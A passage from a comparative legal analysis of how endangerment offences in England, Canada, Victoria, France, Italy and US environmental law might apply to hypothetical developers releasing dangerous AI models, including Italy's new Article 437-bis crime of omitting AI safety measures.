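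In the leading case on the meaning of "risk", inspectors found that the Science Museum in London had not kept a cooling tower properly clean and that the tower's water contained the bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease. The museum's trustees argued that the prosecution had to prove an actual danger to the public, which would have meant showing that bacteria had escaped into the air outside. The Court of Appeal rejected this in March 1993. According to XpertHR's *Risk involves no actual danger*, the court held that "risk" conveys the possibility of danger, and thought that the trustees' definition would greatly weaken a central part of the Act. The court later applied the decision in *Regina v British Steel Plc*.

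This result is close to the opposite of the one in *Trowbridge* and *Davis*, the American cases about guns that could not fire. The bacteria in the tower were dangerous and might have got out, and that was enough to breach section 3. A hosted model with lethal knowledge behind a filter is in much the same position. The prosecutor would not need to show that anybody had got past the filter, or even tried to.

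But the risk must be real, as opposed to hypothetical or fanciful. The Court of Appeal set aside a headmaster's conviction on that ground in *R v Porter*, according to 9SJS, a barristers' chambers. A young pupil at his private school in Wales had fallen on some steps at playtime and later died. Cedar would say that a 1 in 2,000 chance of a stranger carrying out a massacre is fanciful.

Guidance from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the regulator that enforces the Act, suggests otherwise. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) treats a risk of death below about 1 in a million a year to any one person as broadly acceptable, and Cedar's 1 in 60 million is far below that. But it has a separate test for disasters, under which the risk of an industrial site accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if it is greater than 1 in 5,000 a year. Cedar's release would fail this test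 if the danger fell within two and a half years, and the limit for 10,000 deaths would presumably be much stricter than the limit for 50. The guidance is not law and was written with chemical plants in mind, but it shows that British safety regulators take risks of this size seriously even when the risk to each person is tiny.

Cedar's main defence would be that it did everything reasonably practicable. Since *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), English courts have weighed the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avoid it, and an employer is excused only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk. If Cedar could have removed its model's dangerous knowledge for £3 million, it should have done so. British government economists value preventing one death at roughly £2 million, so avoiding Cedar's five expected deaths would be worth about £10 million. Even on the marginal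 figures, which give only one expected death, £3 million is not grossly disproportionate to £2 million.

The calculation is much harder if Cedar could avoid the danger only by not publishing the weights. It would have to include the value of everything people might do with an open model, and the prosecutor would argue that a hosted service could have provided most of that value. Birch has almost no defence on this point if it could have fixed its chatbot in two days.

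Whether section 3 applies to releasing software is less clear. Its wording is broad enough, since publishing models is how a developer conducts its business. Prosecutors have also used the section against companies for what they supplied to others. In a 2009 judgment on The National Archives' website, a firm accused of supplying machinery that broke the safety rules also faced a section 3 charge. But most prosecutions concern places such as building sites and factories, and the section may protect only people in Great Britain. If so, a London court could not consider most of the danger from a model that people download all over the world.

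The HSE also decides which cases to bring, and it usually leaves the safety of consumer products to other regulators. It can decline to prosecute even after a death. In *Pullen, R (on the application of) v Health & Safety Executive*, a mother went to the High Court because the HSE would not prosecute a London council and a housing association over her son's death.

A conviction can cost a company far more than the $5,000 fines in New York and Pennsylvania, because the fine has no upper limit. An individual can go to prison for two years. 2 Hare Court (2019), another barristers' chambers, describes how Faltec, a car parts manufacturer, was fined £1.6 million for three offences. Two concerned outbreaks of Legionnaires' disease from its cooling system, in which four employees and a local resident fell ill, and the third concerned an explosion. The illnesses probably made the fine larger, but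 English sentencing guidelines start from the risk of harm, so a company can expect a substantial fine even if nobody falls ill.

### Canada and the blood donor

Section 180 of the Government of Canada's *Criminal Code* (2019) makes it a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, to commit a common nuisance that "endangers the lives, safety or health of the public". The defendant must have endangered the public through an unlawful act or by failing to carry out a legal duty. Releasing a model is generally lawful, so a Canadian prosecutor would first have to find a legal duty that the developer had broken.

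The Supreme Court of Canada found one in *R v Thornton* (1993). James Thornton gave blood to the Canadian Red Cross although he knew he had tested positive for HIV. The Red Cross's screening caught the infected blood, and no patient received it. He was still convicted of common nuisance. A newspaper index in the University of Saskatchewan Library's *Thornton, James* lists his sentence as 15 months.

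Thornton objected that nothing in the Criminal Code required a donor to disclose HIV. Ontario's Court of Appeal relied on a general common-law duty not to do things that could seriously harm others, according to student notes published by Emond. The Supreme Court relied instead on section 216 of the Code, which requires reasonable care from anyone who gives medical treatment or does "any other lawful act that may endanger the life of another person". In a four-sentence judgment, reproduced in HIV Justice Network's *Canada*, the court held that Thornton broke this duty by not disclosing the infection and "obviously endangered" the public. The judgment does not mention the screening.

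Section 216 may be the most useful provision for a prosecutor outside the United States. It applies whether or not legislators had AI in mind, and publishing the weights of a model that can help to kill people can quite naturally be described as a lawful act that may endanger life. The prosecutor would still have to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Because this is a crime, the courts would probably require a marked departure from what a careful developer would do, not just an ordinary mistake.

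Thornton's case resembles the release of a dangerous model that someone else's safeguard stops. Suppose Cedar uploads its weights to a platform that checks new models before anyone can download them. Cedar knows from its own tests that the model can design a lethal virus but says nothing. The platform's staff find the problem and delete the file. Cedar has done almost exactly what Thornton did, and the fact that the check worked would not be a defence. Ontario's Court of Appeal seems to have reasoned that even a slight chance of catastrophic harm endangers the public, and screening for HIV was not perfect.

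The comparison is weaker if the safeguard belongs to the developer. Thornton did nothing to make his blood safe and left the Red Cross to find the infection. A company that puts its own filter on a hosted model has taken some care, and a court should judge the model and the filter together. Thornton also had no good reason to give infected blood, whereas most uses of a frontier model are beneficial. Finally, his offence lay in failing to disclose the infection. If Cedar had sent the platform its test results along with the weights, the prosecutor would have to argue that uploading the weights at all was careless, and *Thornton* does not settle that.

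Cedar's position is worse than Thornton's in one respect, because anyone can download open weights at once and there is no later check. The anonymity of its victims would not help Cedar either. Alexi's *In what circumstances would donation of blood from unidentified members of society* quotes a passage from *Williams v R* (2001) in which Newfoundland's Court of Appeal said that a donation like Thornton's endangers "unidentified members of society". Williams kept having unprotected sex with his partner after learning that he had HIV. The prosecution accepted that he might well have infected her before he knew, but the appeal court still upheld his conviction for common nuisance, according to the Supreme Court of Canada.

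Canadian prosecutors had much less success using the offence against organisations. In the 1980s, tainted blood products infected about 1,200 Canadians with HIV and nearly 20,000 with hepatitis C. The Advocate (2002) reported that police had charged the Red Cross with six counts of common nuisance, and had also charged Armour, an American drug company. Police alleged that they knew the products might be contaminated and did not screen them, although the technology existed.

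The Red Cross pleaded guilty to a regulatory offence, and prosecutors dropped the criminal charges against it. In 2007 a judge acquitted Armour and several doctors, as KFF Health News' *Judge Acquits Canadian Doctors, U.S. Drug Company in Tainted Blood Case* reports. The Ontario Superior Court of Justice's *Reasons for judgment* (2007) details Armour's internal investigation, the reports of infections among patients and the Canadian authorities' response. The judge concluded that the defendants had behaved reasonably at a difficult time. A developer that had shared its doubts with regulators while the science was unsettled would rely heavily on this case. Birch is more like Thornton, because it read that its chatbot could kill people and told nobody.

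Canadian law is also better suited to prosecuting large companies. For crimes of negligence, section 22.1 of the Code allows a court to add together the conduct of several employees, provided that the senior officers responsible also fell markedly below the proper standard. The combined conduct of Birch's tester, analyst and executive might make the company guilty in Toronto but not in Massachusetts. The prosecutor would first have to persuade the court that common nuisance is a crime of negligence, because section 180 does not specify the required state of mind and the Supreme Court did not discuss it in *Thornton*.

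### Victoria's heavier version of the American offence

Section 22 of Victoria's Crimes Act 1958 makes it a crime to recklessly engage, without lawful excuse, in conduct that "places or may place another person in danger of death". Armstrong Legal's *Conduct Endangering Life* gives the maximum as ten years in prison, five times Pennsylvania's. Section 23 covers danger of serious injury, with a maximum of five years.

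Victorian courts do send people to prison under section 22. Victoria Legal Aid's figures for the Magistrates' Court, which hears the less serious cases, cover July 2011 to June 2014. About 41 per cent of section 22 charges that led to a sentence ended in immediate imprisonment, and only about 8 per cent in a fine.

Recklessness is harder for a prosecutor to prove in Victoria than under the Model Penal Code. In Victoria, people are reckless only if they know that a harmful consequence will probably follow, according to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Recklessness and criminal responsibility*. Under the Model Penal Code, a "substantial" risk can be well below an even chance. The High Court of Australia refused to lower Victoria's standard in 2021. That case was about a different offence, but the commission's *Other recklessness offences in Victoria* finds that the meaning of recklessness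 is fairly consistent across the Crimes Act.

For endangerment, however, the danger must be probable, but death need not be. On the earlier figures for Birch's chatbot, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one user receives the fatal advice. Managers who knew these figures would have known that the release would probably put somebody in danger. Birch could well be guilty, and its managers would face a much longer sentence than in most American states.

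Cedar's managers would say that they thought an attack very unlikely. The prosecutor would answer that the 1 in 2,000 chance was itself the danger, and that the managers were certain that this danger existed. That argument succeeds only if a chance that small counts as a danger of death, which Victorian courts define as an "appreciable risk". In *Mutemeri v Cheesman* (1998), the state's Supreme Court set aside the endangerment conviction of a man with HIV who had had unprotected sex, apparently because the evidence did not establish a large enough risk of infection. Cedar would probably be acquitted, although the judges in that case did not have to consider a risk of 10,000 deaths at once.

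Proving what a defendant foresaw can be difficult. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Analysis of examples* quotes the state's prosecutors on the difficulty of having to rely on what a suspect said in a police interview. A developer's test reports and release memos would be much better evidence. If the defence raises a lawful excuse, the prosecution must also disprove it, whereas in England the defendant must prove a reasonable excuse.

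A similar offence in Victoria's workplace safety law covers anyone who recklessly endangers a person "at a workplace". OHS Reps' *Duty not to recklessly endanger* says that Orbit Drilling was the first company convicted of it, in 2010. One of its workers had died, so the case is no precedent for a conviction when nobody is hurt. The wording does not require the endangered person to be an employee, and a hospital is a workplace. If nurses used Birch's chatbot to check prescriptions there, their patients might count as people endangered at a workplace.

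### France and the AI Act

The French offence, in Article 223-1 of the Penal Code, is the narrowest of these. It punishes anyone who directly exposes another person to an immediate risk of death or permanent disability through a manifestly deliberate breach of a particular duty of care or safety that a statute or regulation imposes. The maximum penalty is a year in prison and a €15,000 fine for an individual, and a €75,000 fine for a company.

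French endangerment law requires an immediate risk, but the injury itself can come much later. In 2017 the Court of Cassation, France's highest criminal court, upheld the convictions of a Corsican building company and its manager for digging in ground that contained asbestos without taking the precautions the law required. Asbestos diseases take decades to appear, and nobody could say whether any of the people who breathed the dust would get one, but the court accepted that breathing it was an immediate risk.

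This helps a prosecutor when harm is slow to appear, but probably not in Cedar's case. The people near the building site had already breathed the dust, whereas nobody has been exposed to anything when Cedar publishes its weights. An attacker still has to download the file, prepare an attack and carry it out, so it would be hard to call publication direct exposure to an immediate risk. Birch's users are closer to the Corsican case, because asking the wrong question exposes them to the danger immediately.

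The prosecutor must also identify a specific legal duty. It has to come from a rule that is objective and clear enough to apply without personal judgment, such as a speed limit, rather than from a general instruction to protect public health. In January 2023 the Court of Cassation threw out an endangerment charge against Agnès Buzyn, health minister at the start of the Covid pandemic, because none of the legal texts cited against her imposed such a duty.

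The EU AI Act is the obvious place to look for such a duty. Since August 2025, Article 55 has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Developers must also assess and mitigate "systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Developers who publish their models' weights are not exempt. A French court would probably accept an EU regulation as a source of duties, since it applies directly in France, but this seems undecided for Article 223-1.

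The duty that Cedar broke, to mitigate systemic risks, is almost certainly too vague. Two careful developers could disagree about how much mitigation is enough, so applying it requires the kind of judgment that the court ruled out in Buzyn's case. The duty to carry out and document adversarial testing is more specific. A developer that deliberately did no testing has broken it, however its details are interpreted.

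This would have a strange result in France. A company that tested its model, learned that it was lethal and released it anyway might escape liability, because it had complied with the specific duty. Yet a company could be guilty if it refused to test and its model turned out to put people in immediate danger. American law produces the opposite result. The French rule at least doesn't reward developers for staying ignorant of their models' dangers, but it may spare the company that knowingly released a lethal model, which is the worse conduct.

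Legislators could fix the problem with more detailed rules. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models contains more specific safety measures, but it is voluntary, so breaking it does not breach a legal duty. The AI Act allows the European Commission to approve a code of practice and give it general validity across the EU, and a prosecutor could then argue that the measures had become binding. Other EU law may already be specific enough to apply to Birch's case. Software that recommends treatment to individual patients can be a medical device, which often needs an outside assessment before anyone may sell it. If Birch had knowingly skipped that step, a prosecutor in Paris would have a stronger case than under the AI Act. Italy's legislators instead wrote an offence specifically for AI.

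### How the offences compare

No court has applied any of these offences to the release of an AI model, and no author appears to have argued in print that one should. English health and safety law would need the smallest extension. The Science Museum case has already settled that a possibility of danger is enough, so the open question is whether section 3 covers software that a company releases to the public. A Canadian court would have to extend section 216 from a blood donor to a developer. A French court would have to accept that the AI Act can supply the duty and that skipping a test is what exposed people to the risk.

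| Offence | Danger required | Fault | Maximum penalty | Likely reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales, section 78 | A risk of serious harm to the public or a section of it | Intention or recklessness | 10 years and an unlimited fine | Cedar possibly; Birch if its users count as a section of the public |
| Great Britain, section 3 | A possibility of danger, if it is real and not fanciful | None, but the employer can prove that it did all that was reasonably practicable | Unlimited fine; 2 years for an individual | Birch probably and Cedar possibly, if the section covers releases |
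| Canada, section 180 | Danger to the public's lives, safety or health, through an unlawful act or breach of a legal duty | Not stated; probably a marked departure from reasonable care | 2 years | Birch probably; Cedar possibly, especially if it hid its test results |
| Victoria, section 22 | Conduct that places or may place another person in danger of death | Knowing that the danger is probable | 10 years | Birch probably; Cedar probably not |
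| France, Article 223-1 | Direct exposure to an immediate risk of death or permanent disability | Deliberate breach of a specific safety duty | 1 year and €15,000; €75,000 for a company | Birch only if it broke a specific rule; Cedar almost certainly not |

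## What does Italy's crime of omitting AI safety measures punish?

Article 437-bis of the Italian Criminal Code makes it a crime to leave safety measures out of a high-risk AI system when this puts people in danger, even if nobody is hurt. The Italian government wrote it for AI, so prosecutors in Milan don't have to argue that an older law covers AI, as prosecutors in Pittsburgh or Toronto would. But it applies only to certain uses of AI, and it probably wouldn't cover Cedar's release of open weights.

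### From the delegation to the decree

Italy's parliament delegated the writing of the offence to the government in Law 132/2025, adopted on 23 September 2025. Article 24 called for new crimes based on the failure to adopt safety measures in AI systems. The crimes could cover negligence as well as intent, but they had to require a concrete danger, meaning one that a prosecutor can prove in the particular case. These limits matter in court because the Italian constitution lets the government legislate only within the terms parliament sets.

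The Council of Ministers approved a draft decree on 10 June 2026 and sent it to parliament two weeks later for an opinion. Senato della Repubblica's *Atto del Governo n. 418* (2026) contains the government's explanatory report on the draft. Ministers approved the final version on 4 August. It became Legislative Decree 160 of 9 September 2026 and came into force on 30 September, according to NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026).

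Much of the legal commentary describes an earlier draft, which the government changed in at least two important ways after June. That draft treated a hospital that uses an AI system the same as the company that designed it. Rinaldini (2026), in *Intelligenza artificiale*, explains that the final text has a separate rule for professional users who intentionally leave out human oversight. The government also reduced the prison sentences for endangering the public.

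### The workplace offence behind it

The new article comes directly after Article 437, which punishes anyone who fails to install equipment or signs meant to prevent disasters or accidents at work, or who removes or damages them. The penalty is six months to five years in prison, or three to ten years if a disaster or accident follows. A factory owner who takes the guard off a metal press can therefore be guilty before anyone is hurt. Prosecutors used Article 437 against managers of ThyssenKrupp's steelworks in Turin, where a fire killed seven workers in December 2007 on a production line with no automatic extinguishing system.

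In Article 437-bis, the equivalent of the guard on a press might be a limit on the doses a medical system can order, or a button that lets a nurse stop it. The new offence is narrower in one way, because it requires concrete danger, which the basic crime in Article 437 does not mention. It is also harder to apply, because an inspector can see whether a press has a guard, but it may take weeks of testing to find out whether an AI system's safeguards work.

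### What a prosecutor has to prove

The main offence covers people who design, train or produce a high-risk AI system or place it on the market, as Domani's *Ecco nuovo reato in materia di "addestramento" dei sistemi di Ia* reports. The government explains in its report on the draft that it listed these stages, along with professional use, to cover everyone with safety duties under the EU AI Act. Those with duties include providers, which develop a system and sell it under their own name, importers, distributors and professional users.

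Professional users now have their own rule, and the word "intentionally" seems to make it lenient. A hospital that decides to run an AI system without anyone watching it could be guilty, but one that carelessly lets its staff training lapse probably could not. This leniency seems reasonable, since a hospital usually knows far less than the developer about how the system might fail.

The prosecutor must then identify a missing safety measure. Meta's *Dlgs di adeguamento della normativa nazionale alle disposizioni dell'AI Act* (2026), a memorandum to parliament, quotes the draft wording, which required technical measures to be *previste* (laid down for one of the listed stages) and *idonee* (suitable for preventing the system from malfunctioning or preventing someone from altering how it works). The offence also covers missing human oversight, such as giving staff no way to check or override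 the system's decisions.

Italy's crime punishes the omission of safety measures, not the dangerous release itself. Suppose Birch adopts every measure the rules require, learns from its tests that its system still kills people, and sells it anyway. Under section 211.2 of the Model Penal Code, a prosecutor would focus on the decision to sell. An Italian prosecutor would have to argue that Birch omitted some further measure, and Birch would answer that no rule required one.

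The omission must also have caused a danger to life, to individual or public safety, or to the security of the State. Rinaldini stresses that a gap in a company's safety procedures is not enough without this causal link. For example, the lack of an override button did not create the danger if a nurse could not have noticed the wrong dose in time. Summaries of the final decree by NT+ Diritto and in Studio Cataldi's *IA* refer only to a "danger". A court should still require a concrete danger, because parliament required one in the delegation.

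The basic form of the crime is an intentional omission. In Italian law, intent can include foreseeing a result and accepting it. The relevant result is the danger, which Birch's managers knew about from their tests, so they would not escape liability by saying that they hoped nobody would die.

The draft also punished grossly negligent omissions, which would fill a large gap in the American offence. Managers who never tested their system could be guilty under the draft even if they were unaware of the risk, because any competent developer would have run the tests. The Italian offence would therefore give companies less reason than the American one to avoid learning about their systems' risks.

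Article 437-bis separately makes it a crime to alter a high-risk system in a way that creates a danger. A hacker who changes the settings of a hospital's AI system could commit this crime. In its explanatory report, the government calls this a closing provision and argues that it would be illogical to punish a company for leaving a system open to tampering but not the outsider who tampers with it.

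### Prison sentences and company fines

The government softened the penalties for endangering the public between the draft and the final decree:

| Conduct | What was in danger | June draft | Decree 160/2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omitting measures | Life or individual safety | 1 to 5 years | 1 to 5 years |
| Omitting measures | Public safety | 2 to 8 years | 1 to 5 years |
| Omitting measures | Security of the State | 2 to 8 years | 2 to 8 years |
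| Altering a system | Life or individual safety | 2 to 6 years | 2 to 6 years |
| Altering a system | Public safety | 3 to 10 years | 2 to 6 years |
| Altering a system | Security of the State | 3 to 10 years | 3 to 10 years |

As a result, a developer whose omission endangers a whole city now faces the same sentencing range as one who endangers a single patient, unless the danger also threatens the State. This is a strange choice for a technology that many people fear because it could hurt thousands at once. A judge can still sentence the first developer nearer the top of the range.

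The draft reduced the penalty for gross negligence by between a sixth and a third. This lowers the range of one to five years to a minimum of eight months and a maximum of four years and two months. The reduced penalty applies only to omissions, since altering a system is a crime only if intentional.

A company can also be liable under a 2001 decree on corporate responsibility, but only if the crime was committed in its interest or to its advantage. Studio Cataldi's *Dal rischio algoritmico al reato-presupposto* (2026) explains that the advantage can be money saved on safety checks or staff, or an earlier product launch. Birch could easily meet this condition if it skipped a month of testing to beat a competitor.

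Rinaldini gives the fine as 600 to 1,000 units. Under the 2001 decree, a unit is worth about €258 to €1,549, depending on the company's finances, so the fine is roughly €155,000 to €1.55 million. That is far more than the ordinary $5,000 maximum in New York or Pennsylvania, but Anthropic earns €1.55 million in about 15 minutes.

A large developer would probably worry more about the other sanctions. A court can suspend or revoke licences connected with the crime, exclude the company from public contracts and subsidies, and ban it from advertising. The court must also confiscate the profit from the crime. The government decided not to let courts shut down a company's business because it thought that would be disproportionate.

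The 2001 decree also deals better than American law with companies in which no single person knows all the relevant facts. Under its Article 8, a company can be liable even if the court cannot identify the individual who committed the crime. An Italian prosecutor would still have to show that somebody at Birch had committed the offence, but would not have to establish whether it was the tester, the analyst or the executive.

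### Only high-risk systems count

The offence covers only high-risk AI systems, as defined in Article 6 of the AI Act. A system can qualify by being a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, if an outside body must assess that product before it is sold. Many medical devices and some machinery fall into this group.

A system can also be high-risk because of its use. Annex III of the Act lists uses in areas such as critical infrastructure, education, recruitment, policing and border control. A system with a listed use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it has little influence on the final decision. This exception does not apply to systems that profile people.

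Rinaldini gives the example of a manufacturer that uses AI to filter job applications. The software may well be high-risk, even though the company's business has nothing to do with AI. But it is hard to see how rejecting an application could endanger the applicant's life. Much of Annex III is about protecting rights, which means that many high-risk systems could never lead to a conviction under Article 437-bis.

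A general-purpose frontier model might help somebody make a nerve agent, but the AI Act does not classify it as high-risk for that reason. Under the Act, a model is one component of an AI system, and developers of the most powerful models have separate duties, including testing under Article 55. A developer that ignores those duties may face an EU fine, but it does not commit the Italian crime just by doing so.

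### Three releases in Italy

Suppose Birch develops a version of its model to set doses on morphine pumps and sells it to Italian hospitals. The pumps give 2,000 doses a day, and Birch found in testing that one dose in 10,000 is large enough to kill. Nurses can't see the dose before the pump delivers it, and they can't stop it.

The pump needs an outside assessment under EU medical device law, so the system is high-risk. Birch has left out human oversight, and at that error rate a patient somewhere will receive a lethal dose about every five days. A prosecutor could charge Birch's managers before the first death because patients are already connected to the pumps. The case would be much weaker if each pump had a mechanical limit that blocked any lethal dose, because the software's mistakes would then endanger nobody.

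The hospitals might also have some responsibility. If Birch had supplied a working override and a hospital deliberately removed the staff meant to use it, the prosecutor would have to charge the hospital's managers under the rule for professional users.

Birch's original chatbot, which answers the public's medical questions, is less certain to qualify. Under the AI Act, this depends on the purpose the provider intends for the system, as shown by its instructions and advertising. If Birch advertises the chatbot as a way to choose a treatment, it may well be a medical device that needs an outside assessment. A general chatbot does not become a medical device just because users ask it the same questions.

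Cedar is in a much safer legal position, even though its managers know that publishing the weights could lead to a deadly attack. Its model is general-purpose, and Cedar does not offer it for any use on the Act's high-risk lists, so Cedar would not commit the offence even if it had done no safety testing. Someone who removed the model's refusals would not commit the alteration offence either, since that also requires a high-risk system.

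Italy has no general endangerment offence like section 211.2 that the prosecutor could use instead. Article 434 of the Criminal Code punishes acts that endanger the public, but only if the defendant aimed to cause a collapse or some other disaster. It would not cover Cedar's managers, who hoped there would be no attack.

Suppose that an Italian engineering firm, Elm, downloads Cedar's weights and builds the model into a controller that decides which lines to disconnect when the national power grid is overloaded. Annex III includes safety components used in supplying electricity, so Elm's system is very likely high-risk, though a program that only forecast electricity prices would not be.

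If Elm leaves out a manual override and the controller is liable to cut power to hospitals, its managers could face one to five years in prison, or two to eight if a blackout would endanger the security of the State. The prosecutor would need evidence of how the controller behaves, perhaps from a simulation in which it repeatedly disconnected the wrong lines.

The prosecutor might also charge Cedar, because the offence covers training and Cedar trained the model inside the controller. Cedar would answer that it never trained a high-risk system. Elm turned the model into one later, without Cedar's involvement, and under Article 25 of the AI Act a company that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose takes on the provider's duties. This defence would probably succeed, but it would be much weaker if Cedar had adapted the model for Elm or advertised it to electricity companies.

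Cedar's location would matter less. Italian criminal law applies if any part of the conduct or its result occurs in Italy. Since Article 437-bis requires an actual danger, a prosecutor can argue that danger to patients in an Italian hospital, or from a blackout in Rome, is a result that occurred in Italy. Trying a Californian executive in person would still require extradition.

### The postponed EU duties

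Italy's offence took effect before most of the EU rules it depends on. In July 2026, an EU amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported that month. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include Elm's grid controller, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which include Birch's pumps.

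Meta complained about this gap to parliament. Meta's lawyers could make a strong argument from the word *previste*. If it refers to measures in the AI Act, a company cannot yet omit them, because the Act does not yet require them. On that reading, the offence would have almost no effect until December 2027, and because the constitution bans retroactive punishment, companies could not be punished later for what they did before then.

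The postponement also seems to cover Article 6 itself, so a company could make the bolder argument that no AI system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply. The prosecutor would answer that the decree adopts the Act's categories but not its timetable. The Italian government approved the final text eight days after the postponement took effect, and could have delayed Article 437-bis too.

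A prosecutor can also look for the required measures in other laws. EU medical device law already requires manufacturers to reduce the risks of their products, including those caused by software, so a court could convict Birch now without relying on the AI Act's postponed duties. Including other laws seems the best reading of *previste*, which does not refer to a particular law. The case against Elm would be harder before December 2027, unless the rules for electricity networks already required a manual override.

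Some systems could avoid the duties for longer. Under Article 111 of the AI Act, the high-risk rules generally don't apply to a system already on the market when they take effect, unless its design later changes significantly, so Elm has a reason to sell its controller before the deadline. A prosecutor could investigate sooner, but only over conduct since 30 September 2026, and a trial judgment on the meaning of *previste* is probably years away.

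### Meta's objections

Meta's main complaint is that developers cannot know in advance which measures are "suitable". The memorandum points out that the draft cited no technical standard, so judges would decide afterwards whether a company had done enough, and different judges might reach different conclusions about the same technology. Meta argued that this violated the constitutional principle that criminal laws must be precise, much as Birch might argue in the United States that "substantial risk" is too vague.

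This is a serious objection, especially before the AI Act's detailed duties apply. But a measure must be both suitable and laid down somewhere, so a judge should not be able to invent one. The government also answers part of the objection in its explanatory report. It limited negligence to gross negligence so that a company would not commit a crime every time it departed from a technical standard in a fast-changing field. If experts disagree about whether a safeguard was necessary, the prosecutor will struggle to prove gross negligence beyond reasonable doubt, but experts are unlikely to disagree that nurses should be able to stop a morphine pump.

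Meta also objected that there is no safe harbour, meaning a set of steps that guarantees immunity, so a company could follow the AI Act completely, obtain a certificate and still face prosecution. It cited the decree's provision that compliance with the Act does not by itself exclude liability, but that provision is part of the rules on civil claims and does not govern the crime. In a criminal trial, a certificate would be strong evidence that the company was not grossly negligent.

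Under the 2001 decree, a company can escape liability if it has adopted and effectively applied a suitable system for preventing this type of crime, so Rinaldini advises companies to document their safety checks. This defence does not protect individual managers, who could go to prison.

The memorandum is less persuasive about misuse. Meta argued that the draft confused the design of a system with a user's decision to do harm with it, and that no developer can foresee every malicious use of a general-purpose system. But most general-purpose models are outside the offence. Even for a high-risk system, the draft referred to technical measures against malfunctions and alterations. If a terrorist uses a system as it was built to work, there may be no malfunction or alteration, so the developer's lack of foresight hardly matters.

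Alteration is a harder problem. Meta said that a developer cannot stop people from changing a system once they have it, which is certainly true of open weights. A court should not convict a company for omitting an impossible measure, but a prosecutor could reply that the company should have kept a high-risk system on its own servers. Meta also feared that "altering" a system might include routine updates. The government says that crime is aimed at people without lawful control of the system. This should protect a developer's own engineers, although stating it in the article itself would have been safer.

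Meta also said that Italy had gone further than any other EU country. Denmark, the only other member state with criminal provisions for the AI Act, had chosen fines without prison. A developer could therefore comply with the Act in the other 26 countries and face prosecution in Italy for the same conduct.

The AI Act does not forbid this. Article 99 leaves the rules on penalties to the member states and allows measures other than fines. Meta conceded elsewhere in its memorandum that member states have discretion over criminal law. The practical complaint still has some force, because a company might leave a useful feature out of its Italian product to avoid the risk. That risk depends mainly on whether Italian judges demand more safeguards than EU law requires.

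Meta also overstated the penalties. It said the offence carried three to ten years in prison, but in the draft that range applied only to people who altered a system and endangered the public or the State. The maximum for omitting a safety measure was eight years, with a reduction for gross negligence.

Meta proposed limiting the crime to breaches of a specific duty that applies to the defendant under the AI Act. This would make the law much clearer, but the offence would have little effect before December 2027 and, as under French law, a company that knowingly sells a lethal system could go unpunished. The government's separate treatment of professional users meets a small part of Meta's request to match liability to each company's role.

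### The Italian lawyers' criticisms

Before the government had published a draft, Italian criminal lawyers objected that parliament had delegated the creation of new crimes without giving clear criteria for defining them. The objection seems fair about the safety measures, since parliament left the government to decide which omissions to punish. Parliament was more precise about the harm to be avoided. It required concrete danger, and that requirement is now one of the main protections for defendants.

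Rinaldini approves of the decision to punish only omissions that put important interests at risk, but worries about how judges will apply gross negligence. Even a careful company may be unable to predict how a complex AI system will behave. If judges assume that a dangerous result proves a serious mistake, they will in practice impose strict liability, which conflicts with the constitutional rule that criminal responsibility is personal. Cautious companies might then leave the market.

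The danger is greatest after an accident, when a missing safeguard can look obvious. A judge could reduce it by asking what competent developers were doing when the company sold the system, and whether the company's own staff had asked for the safeguard. Elm's managers would then have a reasonable defence if the controller failed in a way that no simulation had predicted, but almost none if, to save money, they had refused their engineers' request for a manual override.

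## Which other AI offences have been proposed or enacted?

Italy appears to be the only country with a crime in force that punishes concrete danger from high-risk AI systems in general. Legislators elsewhere have dealt with one danger at a time, such as self-driving cars, chatbots that talk to children, or software that makes sexual images. None of the offences they have enacted clearly covers Cedar's release of open weights. But several relieve prosecutors of proving something that would be difficult to prove under section 211.2 of the Model Penal Code, and a legislature that wanted to cover Cedar's conduct could borrow their wording.

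### Knowing endangerment in environmental law

The American hazardous waste statute contains a crime called knowing endangerment. It covers anyone who handles hazardous waste in breach of certain rules while knowing that this puts somebody else in "imminent danger" of death or serious bodily injury (official text on govinfo). An individual faces up to fifteen years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000. The fine for an organisation can reach $1 million, according to the EPA's *Criminal Provisions of the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act (RCRA)*.

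The prosecutor must prove that the defendant broke one of the ordinary waste rules, for example by storing waste without a permit. The breach must also have put somebody in imminent danger, and the defendant must have known this. Under the federal code, as republished by the website CustomsMobile, people know the result of their conduct if they are aware or believe that the conduct is "substantially certain to cause danger". An individual is responsible only for what he or she actually knew or believed.

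This is a higher standard than recklessness, but the defendant only has to be substantially certain of the danger, and can think an injury unlikely. On the earlier figures for Birch's chatbot, there was a 63 per cent chance that at least one user would receive the fatal advice before the fix. Managers who knew that figure were not substantially certain that a user would receive it, but they would be if the chatbot had ten times as many medical conversations and they knew this raised the chance above 99.99 per cent.

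In 1984, Congress made the crime easier to prove by removing the requirement that prosecutors also show "extreme indifference to human life" or an inexcusable disregard for it, according to the amendment notes on govinfo. It also raised the maximum prison sentence to fifteen years. The removed requirement resembles the depraved indifference that makes New York's felony so hard to use against a company.

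Protex Industries was the first company convicted under the section. It bought used 55-gallon drums, many of which had held toxic chemicals, and cleaned and repainted them to ship its own products. A jury convicted the company on sixteen of nineteen counts. Three of the nineteen charged it with endangering three employees. In *U.S. v. Protex Industries, Inc* (1989), the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, described the workers' protection as "woefully inadequate".

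Government experts testified that two of the employees certainly had a form of solvent poisoning that changes personality and weakens impulse control. They may also have had a worse form that permanently damages memory and concentration. An expert could not show that the third employee was ill when examined, though that employee might have been ill earlier and recovered. All three had a permanently higher risk of cancer.

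Protex argued that the milder illness was not a serious bodily injury, and that a higher risk of an unspecified cancer at an unspecified time was not enough either. It also objected to the trial judge's definition of imminent danger, which covered conditions that "could reasonably be expected" to cause death or serious injury. The Tenth Circuit rejected these arguments and upheld the conviction.

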